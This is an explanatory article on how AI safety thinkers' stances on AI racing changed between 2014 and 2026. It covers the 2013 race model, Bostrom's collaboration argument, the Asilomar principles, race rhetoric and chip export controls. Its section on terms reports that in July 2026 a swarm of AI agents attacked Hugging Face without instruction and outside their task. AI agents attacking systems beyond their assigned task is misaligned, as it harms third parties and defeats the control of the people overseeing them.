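# How AI safety thinkers changed their stance on national AI racing, 2014 to 2026

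## What the disagreement over AI racing is about

Racing, in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), means developing AI faster, or with fewer precautions, than one would if no rival were close. Both companies and countries can race. In the mid-2010s the people most worried about advanced AI mostly warned against racing, because they thought developers in a hurry would skimp on safety. By 2024 some of the most prominent among them argued that the United States and its allies had to stay ahead of China. In September 2026 one of them, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the most advanced development while keeping the American lead. Throughout, they have disagreed about whether the world is safer when a careful developer, or a democratic country, is ahead.

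"AI safety thinker" is a loose label for any researcher, writer, funder or company leader who has publicly treated severe harm from advanced AI as a central concern. People who fit it can disagree about nearly everything else. For example, Katja Grace, who led a large 2023 survey of AI experts, wants the world to stop dangerous AI soon, while Dario Amodei runs a company that builds some of the most capable AI systems.

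Amodei is also one of several company founders in the group, and founders have a financial interest in the arguments they make. When Amodei called for a slower pace, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was ahead of its main rival, OpenAI. A slowdown binding on everyone might benefit the leading company, but a call to build quickly, before China does, would benefit it too. Commercial interest can explain either position, so it is a reason to check a founder's argument but a poor guide to whether the argument is true. For readers who dismiss company leaders' views, Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, points to academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who also warn of losing control of AI and have no such conflict of interest.

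### Terms

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked them to, and the attack had nothing to do with their task, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Misuse means that a user directs an AI system to do something terrible and it complies. A misaligned system threatens whoever builds it, including the winner of a race, whereas the danger of an authoritarian state armed with advanced AI depends on who wins. Much of the disagreement over racing depends on how heavily a person weighs one of these fears against the other.

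Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. It would outdo the best scientists, lawyers and generals at their own jobs, so a program that is superhuman only at chess does not qualify. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. They distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Some writers speak of winning and losing the race because they think whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world, whereas in most industries the runner-up still does well.

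Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability. The 2,778 experts in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Other forecasts give much earlier dates. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario of the near future, in 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI. Their median estimates were somewhat later, because a forecast can favor an early year and still spread much of its probability over later ones. Arguments about timelines often confuse the most likely year with the median.

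Whether a company is racing, as defined above, depends on what it would have done without a rival. A company that cuts a month of safety tests because a competitor is about to release a product is racing, but working fast doesn't count if the company runs every test it would have run anyway. Outsiders can easily accuse a company of racing because they can see its speed, but the accusation is hard to settle because they can seldom see what the company would have done otherwise.

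A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of the next, usually measured in months. If an American company finishes a model in January and a Chinese company matches it in June, the American lead was five months. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in, by how much and for how long, and why model quality should count for more than energy, manufacturing or alliances. Different measures of a lead also can't be converted into one another. For example, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, but a lead in months can't be calculated from those percentages.

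The length of the lead matters most to people who hope to use the time gained for safety work instead of further progress. Some estimates are discouraging. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month to use this way. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is far shorter.

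### Companies and countries

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others compete for customers, investors and staff, while the United States and China compete for military and economic power. A policy that helps with one of these races may do nothing for the other. Export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making tools abroad, can lengthen the American lead over China without easing the pressure between American companies. A law limiting how fast all American developers could advance AI would ease that pressure, but it would shorten the national lead unless China slowed as well. Congress could slow every American company at once, but no comparable authority has power over both the American and Chinese governments.

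The national race may not exist in the form people usually describe. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who calls the story of a US–China race for global dominance largely a fiction and says the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies. Rendall and colleagues likewise find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They worry that American talk of a race could start one. China might also decide to race for its own reasons, so evidence about its present aims settles only part of the question.

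Yet people constantly switch between the race among companies and the race among nations, partly because the same words fit both. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which the competitors are called "teams", which a reader can take to mean companies or nations. A more solid reason is that the American lead over China consists largely of the lead held by the best American companies, so a decision by one of them to slow down can look like a national concession. Within days of Amodei's September proposal, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) treated the company's plan as a concession to China, although the plan was meant to preserve the American lead.

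Self-interest also plays a part, because a company that wants fewer rules can argue that its own progress defends the country. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, describes industry witnesses who presented American AI companies' work as serving the nation's values and interests, and some senators who adopted this view. Abiri finds the same argument in OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the US government, in which the company warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

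The slide also happens among safety thinkers, who have less commercial motive. In *Against SURA*, the essayist Alexander (2026) defends a fallback plan in which the AI companies that take misalignment seriously get as far ahead as they can, then spend their lead on safety research. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) replies that this works the same way as a plan for American dominance, since in each case the self-declared good side hurries to build a dangerous thing first. The plans are similar in that respect, but Alexander measures the lead against the next careless company, which may well be American, and he wants the lead only so that it can be used up, whereas a government seeking dominance would want to keep it.

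### Four stances

One way to avoid a race is to cooperate so that losing matters less and nobody has much reason to cut corners on safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging rival projects, none of which requires anyone to stop developing AI.

Another approach is to seek a democratic lead, meaning that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian states, above all China, in advanced AI. In Amodei's 2024 version, the entente strategy, a coalition of democracies gains an advantage and then offers terms to other countries. Supporters usually want the lead both to deny power to authoritarian governments and to have time to spend on safety. These aims eventually conflict, because a rival can catch up while the leader spends time on safety.

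A third group wants rivals to slow down together, under limits that each side can verify the other is keeping. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends this course and describes a future in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the full scenario, humanity also makes all AI research public and allows dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders, which is nearly the opposite of guarding a lead.

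The remaining stance is to stop regardless of what others do. Alexander calls this SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and applies it to individual employees and countries as well as companies. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue.

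Most people in the debate hold more than one of these positions. Cooperation and a verified slowdown are easy to combine, since the slowdown is a demanding kind of cooperation. People who support both a verified slowdown and a democratic lead usually treat the slowdown as their first choice and the lead as a fallback. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. He would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. Alexander has a similar ranking for companies. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which he puts a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most careful companies second. Amodei pursues both aims at the same time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he favours talks with China on AI safety and wants to keep export controls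 in place. The parties disagree about whether these controls give China a reason to negotiate or a reason to refuse.

A country cannot both seek a lead in AI and stop developing it regardless of what rivals do, because stopping means accepting that it may lose the lead. A person can still combine the two positions by applying them at different levels, such as the company and the country. An engineer might quit an AI company because they think nobody should build the systems it is developing, and still support export controls against China.

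The safety researcher Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a position in between. One company stops training first, without waiting for an agreement, and resumes if its pause does not lead others to pause. This pause is conditional because it lasts only if rivals join, but it begins unilaterally. Much of the argument in late 2026 concerned mixed proposals like this one, and people sometimes disagreed less than they seemed to. Mowshowitz, for example, notes that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause, and thinks the practical differences between the two of them are smaller than they first appear.

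### Three phases

The debate has had three phases. In the first, AI safety thinkers argued mostly against racing. In the second, well under way by 2024, tension with China, shorter timelines and the AI companies' strategies made the case for a democratic lead more prominent. In the third, during 2026, people inside the leading companies called for a slowdown, and a dispute began over whether anyone should stop alone.

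These are phases in the public argument, and many people kept their first view. Grace's 2023 article was titled "AI is not an arms race", and Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, still holds that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than the risk of stopping too much. People who changed their minds did not all move in the same direction. According to Alexander, the conventional wisdom in the AI safety community until about 2023 was that a global pause was unlikely and that careful companies should prepare to use up a lead. Hopes for a pause rose only after ChatGPT had made the public pay attention to AI.

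The main dates are these:

- October 2013: Armstrong and colleagues publish a mathematical model of a race to build the first advanced AI.
- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence*.
- October 2022: The US government restricts exports of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
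- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, publishes *Situational Awareness*, with a chapter titled "The free world must prevail".
- October 2024: Amodei sets out the entente strategy, and Tegmark publishes a rebuttal.
- April 2025: Kokotajlo and colleagues publish *AI 2027*.
- July 2026: The AI Futures Project publishes *AI 2040*, its plan for a joint US–Chinese slowdown.
- September 2026: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
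- 31 October 2026: Alexander publishes *Against SURA*.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic announces that it has put off training its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports.

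## The early case against racing

Much of the reasoning behind the early warnings about racing came from an October 2013 paper by Armstrong and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, republished in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. They assumed that the first true AI would be extremely powerful, and that skimping on precautions would make a disaster more likely. They then worked out how careful a developer would choose to be if it wanted both to win and to avoid a disaster.

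### How the 2013 model works

Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That team's safety level is the chance that its AI succeeds; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

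Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.7, while another has a capability of 0.6 and chooses 0.3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so the less capable team wins by 0.3 to 0.2, and there is a 70% chance that its AI causes a disaster. The losing team's precautions don't reduce that risk, because it depends only on the winner's safety level.

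A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team that builds a safe AI gets 1, and each of the others gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much a team loses when a rival builds safe AI instead. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity. They left aside values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

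The remaining inputs are the number of teams, n, and the spread of their capabilities. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu). When µ is small, a team can easily overtake a more skilled rival by skimping on safety, but skimping helps little when µ is large because skill then mostly decides the race.

The paper's predictions are Nash equilibria, sets of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. Real teams might reach one gradually, with each repeatedly lowering its safety a little in response to the others.

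### What the teams know about one another

How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. In the no-information case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

If a team in this position cuts its safety, s, by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity, so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also adds to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With n teams, these have probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), and every team chooses this level of safety, or 1 if the formula gives more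 than 1. Doubling the number of teams therefore lowers safety exactly as much as doubling their enmity.

With private information, each team knows its own capability, x, but not the other teams'. It then chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. For two teams (n = 2) with an enmity of 1 (e = 1), each team's safety level is half its own capability.

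When information is public, every team knows how capable the others are. The most capable team always wins, but it can't be as careful as it would like if another team is close behind.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
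| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Comparing these numbers is informative, but they are not forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure enmity or capability on the model's scale. More enmity never makes the race safer, and usually makes it more dangerous. More teams usually make it more dangerous too. But with private information and a large spread of capabilities, extra teams reduce the risk, because the winner of a large field is probably a strong team that doesn't need to take risks. For example, with µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to about 0.5%.

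Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows anything about any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is right behind it, has a reason to cut corners that an ignorant team lacks. Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on the other inputs. In the table, public information is safer for two teams with an enmity of 0.5. But when µ is 6 and the enmity is 1, two teams face a 4% chance of disaster with private information and 16% with public information. This is because every team must be weak for the winner to be reckless with private information, while with public information the top two only need to be close in capability.

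It is unclear how to act on this finding. Armstrong and colleagues doubted that outsiders could control what teams know, and noted that secrecy can hinder trust. Rendall and colleagues count secrecy among the harms of a race because it hinders robust public debate about the risks. Agreements to slow down also require each side to know a good deal about what the other is doing. In the model, though, teams can use information only to compete, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of information that rivals exchange to check that both are keeping a promise.

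The model's three conditions also leave out the one AI companies are probably in now. They can test their rivals' public products but not their unreleased systems. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this situation in a newer model, in which companies see each other's progress only after a delay.

### A leader and one rival

The two-team race with public information is the version closest to later arguments about a national lead. If the leader is ahead in capability by D and chooses a safety level of s, the rival can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D to make up for its lower capability.

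If the rival stays behind, the leader's AI is safe with probability s, and the rival then gets 1 − e, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e). If the rival undercuts the leader's safety level, it wins the race and has a chance just below s − D of getting 1. Undercutting is therefore worthwhile when s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can keep its place with any safety level up to D/e. It gains nothing by choosing less, so it picks D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

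With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader chose 0.3 instead, the rival could win with any safety below 0.1. The rival would then have less than a 10% chance of avoiding disaster, but with an enmity of 1 it gets nothing by losing, so it would accept that risk.

Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.4, as does halving the enmity to 0.5. With the enmity halved, a rival that stays behind can expect 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and it could get no more by undercutting the leader. Making both changes raises safety to 0.8. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

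So the model supports both reducing hostility and widening the lead, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Both sides of the later disagreement over whether to improve relations with China or outcompete it could have cited the model.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended only some of the measures their formula allows. Besides the ways of building trust described earlier, they suggested steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. They did not propose helping any particular team get further ahead, though their proposal that teams merge could have that effect. For example, if three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the leader is ahead by 0.1. If the top two merge and the new team is as capable as the better of them, the lead becomes 0.5, and at an enmity of 1 the winner's safety rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

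For Armstrong and his co-authors, a lead was useful only because it gave the leader room to take precautions. They measured it in precautions rather than months, so a leader with a lead of 0.2 could take a fifth of all possible precautions and still tie with a rival that took none. Later plans to use a lead for safety rest on this idea.

One complication in using the formula to defend a national lead is that D is the gap in capability before anyone has decided how careful to be. A country can increase D by hiring better researchers or by slowing its rival with export controls. Cutting its own precautions lowers s and leaves D unchanged. An instruction to "go faster" could mean increasing D or cutting precautions, which have opposite effects on safety.

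All the teams in the model have the same aims and the same enmity, so a longer Chinese lead would make the world safer by exactly as much as a longer American one. The case for a democratic lead therefore needs another premise, for example that a democracy would use its lead more carefully or that its victory would be better for the world.

Although the paper gives every team the same enmity, the derivation of D/e uses only the rival's, so the leader's safety depends on how bad losing would be for the team in second place. A leader that wants room for precautions therefore has a selfish reason to make its rival less afraid of losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the 2013 model to companies that promise in advance to share any enormous profits from AI. In the model, such a promise would lower enmity, provided the rival believed it.

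### What the model leaves out

The lead and the enmity are independent in the formula, but in reality a rival may become more hostile as it falls further behind, an instance of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity 0.5, which gives a safety of 0.4. Doubling the lead would raise safety to 0.8 if the enmity stayed the same. But if the longer lead alarmed the rival so much that its enmity rose to 1, safety would still be 0.4. If the enmity had started at 0.25, doubling the lead while the enmity rose to 1 would have cut safety from 0.8 to 0.4. A longer lead improves safety only if it grows by a larger proportion than the enmity does, and the model can't be used to estimate whether that is likely.

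Some officials may well also feel more hostility than the paper's maximum enmity of 1. Rendall and colleagues worry that officials in a future race could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they regarded falling behind as unacceptable, though an enmity of 1 is already enough to produce this behaviour.

The teams in the model also play only once, so none of them can earn a reputation. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), the race between two teams has many rounds. The teams share the market in proportion to their speed, but customers may discover that a team has ignored safety and refuse its products. This gives even a selfish team some reason to be careful. *To regulate or not* (2019) has a similar race, in which careful teams spend more and move more slowly, and in its main version only the careless team suffers if things go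 wrong. This describes a faulty product reasonably well but a loss of control over advanced AI poorly, because losing control would harm the careful team as well, and a ruined reputation would come too late to matter.

The model also leaves out treaties. Armstrong and colleagues say in one sentence that teams could agree to move away from a dangerous equilibrium, but they don't model how such an agreement would work or what would happen to a team that broke it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives two countries a choice between racing and a moratorium, with payoffs much like those in the 2013 model. Racing means a safety level of 0.85 instead of 1. Being ahead makes a country likelier to win but doesn't guarantee it, because nobody is sure what superintelligence requires. Self-interest alone can lead a country to prefer the moratorium if it would lose little by coming second, since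 a somewhat better chance of winning then isn't worth the extra danger.

Another simplification in the 2013 formula is that only the winner can cause a disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* instead treats research as adding to a danger that all the companies share. If this is closer to the truth, a careful leader with a long lead protects the world less than the formula implies, because the trailing companies are dangerous too.

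The omission that matters most for later arguments may be the time it takes to learn how to make an AI system safe. A team in the 2013 model can have as much safety as it wants if it accepts a lower score, whereas real developers have to discover how to make their systems safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this point in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), using a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which a developer is safe only while its most capable system remains below the level it knows how to handle. Safety research raises this level, and research into better AI raises the capability of the systems. A developer that races has less time at each stage to study its current systems and use them as research assistants, so it reaches the next stage less prepared. On this view, a lead makes a developer safer only if the developer uses it to slow down.

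### Bostrom's argument for collaboration

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much larger readership. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, Bostrom describes a "race dynamic" in which all sides sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. This can arise when several projects are close to building AI and the first to succeed will benefit greatly.

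Bostrom wanted the projects to collaborate. He expected that they would then invest more in safety and share their ideas about it. AI would arrive more slowly, giving people more time to consider how to respond. Collaboration would also reduce the risk of conflict over the race and spread the gains more evenly. He thought an agreement to share the gains might be easier to reach than people expect, because a second fortune adds less to a person's life than the first. He noted that this might change if future technology gave people new things to buy, such as extra years of life.

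Bostrom thought the best time to agree was early, while nobody knew who would come out ahead. Similarly, the 2013 paper he co-wrote found that teams are more careful when they don't know one another's capabilities. But early on, few people think the project is important enough to need an agreement, so he suggested starting with a statement of principle. His "common good principle" holds that people should build superintelligence only for the good of everyone and in keeping with widely shared ethical ideals.

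Bostrom's view of a lead was more mixed than the D/e formula suggests. In later work he worried that openness about source code and scientific results could make the race closer just as advanced AI was arriving, so that no team could win while using a safety method that slowed its work or reduced its AI's performance. A team with a comfortable lead could use such methods and still win. But he also took seriously the possibility that whoever built superintelligence first would become a "singleton", a single decision-maker for the whole world. The leader's goals matter more as the lead grows, and the common good principle was a way to settle those goals in advance.

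The argument had critics from the start. In comments on the chapter for the reading group, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who later worked at OpenAI, said Bostrom's race model was probably too simple to fit reality well, and doubted that safety and capability conflict. He suggested that customers might reward careful companies, and that if AI systems need to work closely with people over long periods, making them safer could also make them more useful. One reader replied that listing cases in which incentives favor safety doesn't help much, because the cases worth worrying about are those in which incentives discourage it.

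Brundage and the 2013 model both seem to be partly right. Some precautions, like training a chatbot to follow instructions, make a product both safer and easier to sell, and Brundage had this sort in mind. Others, like holding back a finished system for three months of tests, cost a company money and give rivals time to catch up. The 2013 model describes precautions of the second kind, so it exaggerates the danger to the extent that developers can rely on the first.

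Bostrom also said that a race may reduce precautions to the minimum, but *Superintelligence 28* notes that many models predict a milder result. A team that spends nothing on safety would gain nothing of value by winning, so it would usually do better to accept a lower chance of winning something valuable. In the 2013 model, teams abandon safety completely only when capability hardly matters. Otherwise, they end up with less safety than they would want without rivals.

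Other readers doubted the proposed solutions more than the argument that racing was dangerous. One feared that a large international project would be slow, over budget and full of bugs, and preferred a single small team, monitored and checked for flaws by outside groups. Another thought everyone would endorse the common good principle beforehand, but whoever gained an advantage would then decline to share it. This doubt later helped the case for a democratic lead, because if the winner can ignore the principle, everyone else has a reason to want a winner they trust.

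### The Asilomar principle

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that later called for a six-month pause, held a conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The AI conference produced 23 principles. The one titled "Race Avoidance" reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

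In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, published on the institute's website, Conn (2017) explained the principle. The first team to make a breakthrough gets money, prestige and market power, so AI builders have plenty of reasons to hurry. Conn presented this benefit to the leading company as the problem and did not suggest that a lead might be good for anybody else.

The principle's wording is narrower than its title. Under it, teams should avoid corner-cutting, but they don't have to slow down or stop trying to be first. Two companies that compete fiercely while keeping to the same safety tests would comply with it. So would a company that is far ahead and uses the extra time for precautions. Someone who wants democracies to lead in AI could therefore consistently endorse the principle, at least for companies within the democratic coalition.

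The last of the 23 principles is harder to reconcile with a national lead. As *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records, it would permit superintelligence only if it serves widely shared ethical ideals and benefits everyone, "rather than one state or organization". This is close to Bostrom's common good principle but adds a clause about states. A country that kept the benefits of superintelligence for itself would violate the principle, but one that developed it first and then shared the benefits might not. People who later defended a national lead usually promised something like that.

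A separate principle dealt with arms races in autonomous weapons. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Future of Life Institute (2017) that countries should avoid an AI arms race, but that whether they could was perhaps "a much harder question". He hoped countries would discuss the risks together, as they had with atomic and biological weapons, and perhaps agree on limits.

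The race-avoidance principle has the same weakness. It doesn't define the safety standards, and it includes no way to detect or penalize teams that cut corners. In the 2013 model, a promise like this would change nothing by itself, because each team would still do better by breaking it. But it could have some effect by making teams trust one another more, which would lower enmity, or by embarrassing those that broke it.

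The principle spread as a statement of what respectable developers ought to do. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to success. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) repeats the race-avoidance principle word for word. Universities also took up the subject. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), an essay on how states might cooperate over AI, appeared in a Yale student journal and grew out of its author's seminar with Allan Dafoe on the global politics of AI.

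### The danger of talking about a race

At the time of the Asilomar conference, researchers were mostly imagining a possible future race. In 2017 national leaders began to talk as if it had started. Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and the Chinese government published a plan to build a first-mover advantage. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) responded in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* by distinguishing the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. They ran two research centres at Cambridge University, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had thanked Ó hÉigeartaigh, among others, for discussing the 2013 model.

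Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that talk of a race reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a few talented researchers. But they worried that this talk could make conflict more likely and encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance. They asked what researchers could do about this, and looked for other ways to describe the effort to build powerful AI that would encourage cooperation.

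The 2013 model helps explain how words alone could start a race. In the model, a team chooses its precautions based on how close it thinks its rival is and how bad it thinks losing would be. If politicians persuade an AI company that a rival is close behind and that losing would be a catastrophe, the company has a reason to take more risks, even if both claims are false. The rival sees this and takes more risks too, so the two end up in a real race.

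The paper's warning about competition was well received, including by people connected with the industry. The paper shared the best paper prize at a 2018 conference on AI and ethics. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Best Paper Award* notice, the Partnership on AI, an organisation of leading AI firms, sponsored the prize. These firms were competing for the same researchers at the time.

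Some military experts who were not particularly worried about misalignment also made a version of the argument. A 2019 article presented by CNAS, a defence think tank in Washington, argued that the main danger for each country was the belief in a race, rather than falling behind, because that belief would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems in a hurry. The article also dismissed the idea of a robot uprising, which shows that a person could reject most of what AI safety thinkers believed and still agree with them about racing.

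A talk from the following year shows most clearly that Ó hÉigeartaigh thought a lead in ordinary AI could do some good, but worried about a decisive lead in AGI, whoever held it. The slides (Ó hÉigeartaigh 2019, in *AGI*) acknowledge that competition can drive innovation, and describe the AI of the time as many different competitions whose leaders keep changing. Ó hÉigeartaigh asked whether a race to AGI might be different, with no room for many winners and a leader who might become impossible to catch, and listed "What if race is won?" among the concerns. Ideally, in Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, AGI would come from a global project, and people everywhere would be confident of sharing in the benefits.

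Winning also requires a finish line. The 2013 model assumes one, because the game ends when the first team builds AI. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, an expert named Harding denies there is any point after which a nation has won. If that is correct, the enmity in the model should be low, since a country that comes second one year can catch up the next. Those who expect superintelligence to arrive suddenly and give its owner overwhelming power will think Harding is mistaken, and will still see the stakes of losing as very high.

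Better language has a limited effect if the competition is already under way. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, agrees that a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely, whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". But it also concludes that an AI race had in practice long been under way, and that people had begun to think in terms of in-groups and out-groups. A government that stops calling its rival an opponent may calm a rival that was only reacting to such talk, but it will have much less effect on one that wants the lead for its own reasons. Someone who believed that China wanted the lead for its own reasons had grounds to look for a policy that would work without China's goodwill.

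## How US–China tension made chip controls a safety policy

Limiting China's supply of advanced chips was a policy of this kind. It needed help from the few other countries that make chips and chip-making tools, but not from China. Meanwhile, AI safety researchers were working out how governments could control AI by controlling the hardware it runs on. Some of the people who wrote the American controls came from a think tank that a funder of AI safety work had paid to launch.

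### China's 2017 plan and its American readers

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China aimed to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition and called for using it to strengthen national defence.

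They also admitted that China was behind. It lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers. They wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", but their opening list of risks included lost jobs and privacy violations and left out misalignment.

American defence and technology circles paid most attention to the plan's dates. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, who chaired both Google's parent company and a Pentagon advisory board, summarised the plan for a Washington audience. CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017) records him saying that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025, and "by 2030 they will dominate the industries of AI". This exaggerated the 2025 goal, which was to lead in some technologies. Schmidt compared the moment to the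 Soviet launch of Sputnik. Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, told Clark (2017), in *Our Artificial Intelligence ‘Sputnik Moment’ Is Now*, that the speech made him picture the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev banging his shoe and promising to bury the West. A month later CNAS's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) criticised people in the military and Silicon Valley who had scoffed at the plan, and exaggerated the 2025 goal in the same way.

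Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, gave a calmer reading of the Chinese government's AI plan. They pointed out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. On this view, the state was partly joining a commercial boom, so its plan is weaker evidence of a national drive to overtake America.

Schmidt wanted more money for research and easier immigration for scientists, and guessed that the US and China might be level in about five years. He didn't propose holding China back. That idea came later, and it relied on one of the weaknesses the Chinese drafters had admitted, the lack of high-end chips.

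### Why computing power looked governable

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", to build an AI system. A government will struggle to restrict AI through data or algorithms, because anyone can copy them once they are public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Compute comes from chips, which are easier to control because they are physical objects.

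Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the argument in detail in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Large AI projects are easy to detect because they need thousands of chips in one place and a lot of electricity and cooling. Only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Regulators can also count chips and measure their speed, which they can't do with talent.

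Advanced chips also have very few suppliers. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for manufacturing the most advanced chips designed by other companies. To print the circuits, TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The American company Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing AI processors for data centres. A few governments could therefore control nearly the whole supply.

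Chips mattered because developers had found that more compute reliably produced better AI. Over 13 years, the compute developers used to train notable systems had grown by a factor of about 350 million.

A government can use these facts to enforce safety rules on everyone, American and Chinese companies alike. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip register, mandatory reporting of large training runs, physical limits on how many chips can work together, and a requirement that several parties approve risky training runs. A government can also use the same facts to deny chips to a rival while its own companies carry on as before. Sastry and colleagues treat export controls as an existing form of compute governance, but warn that they can worsen international tension and encourage the rival to make its own chips.

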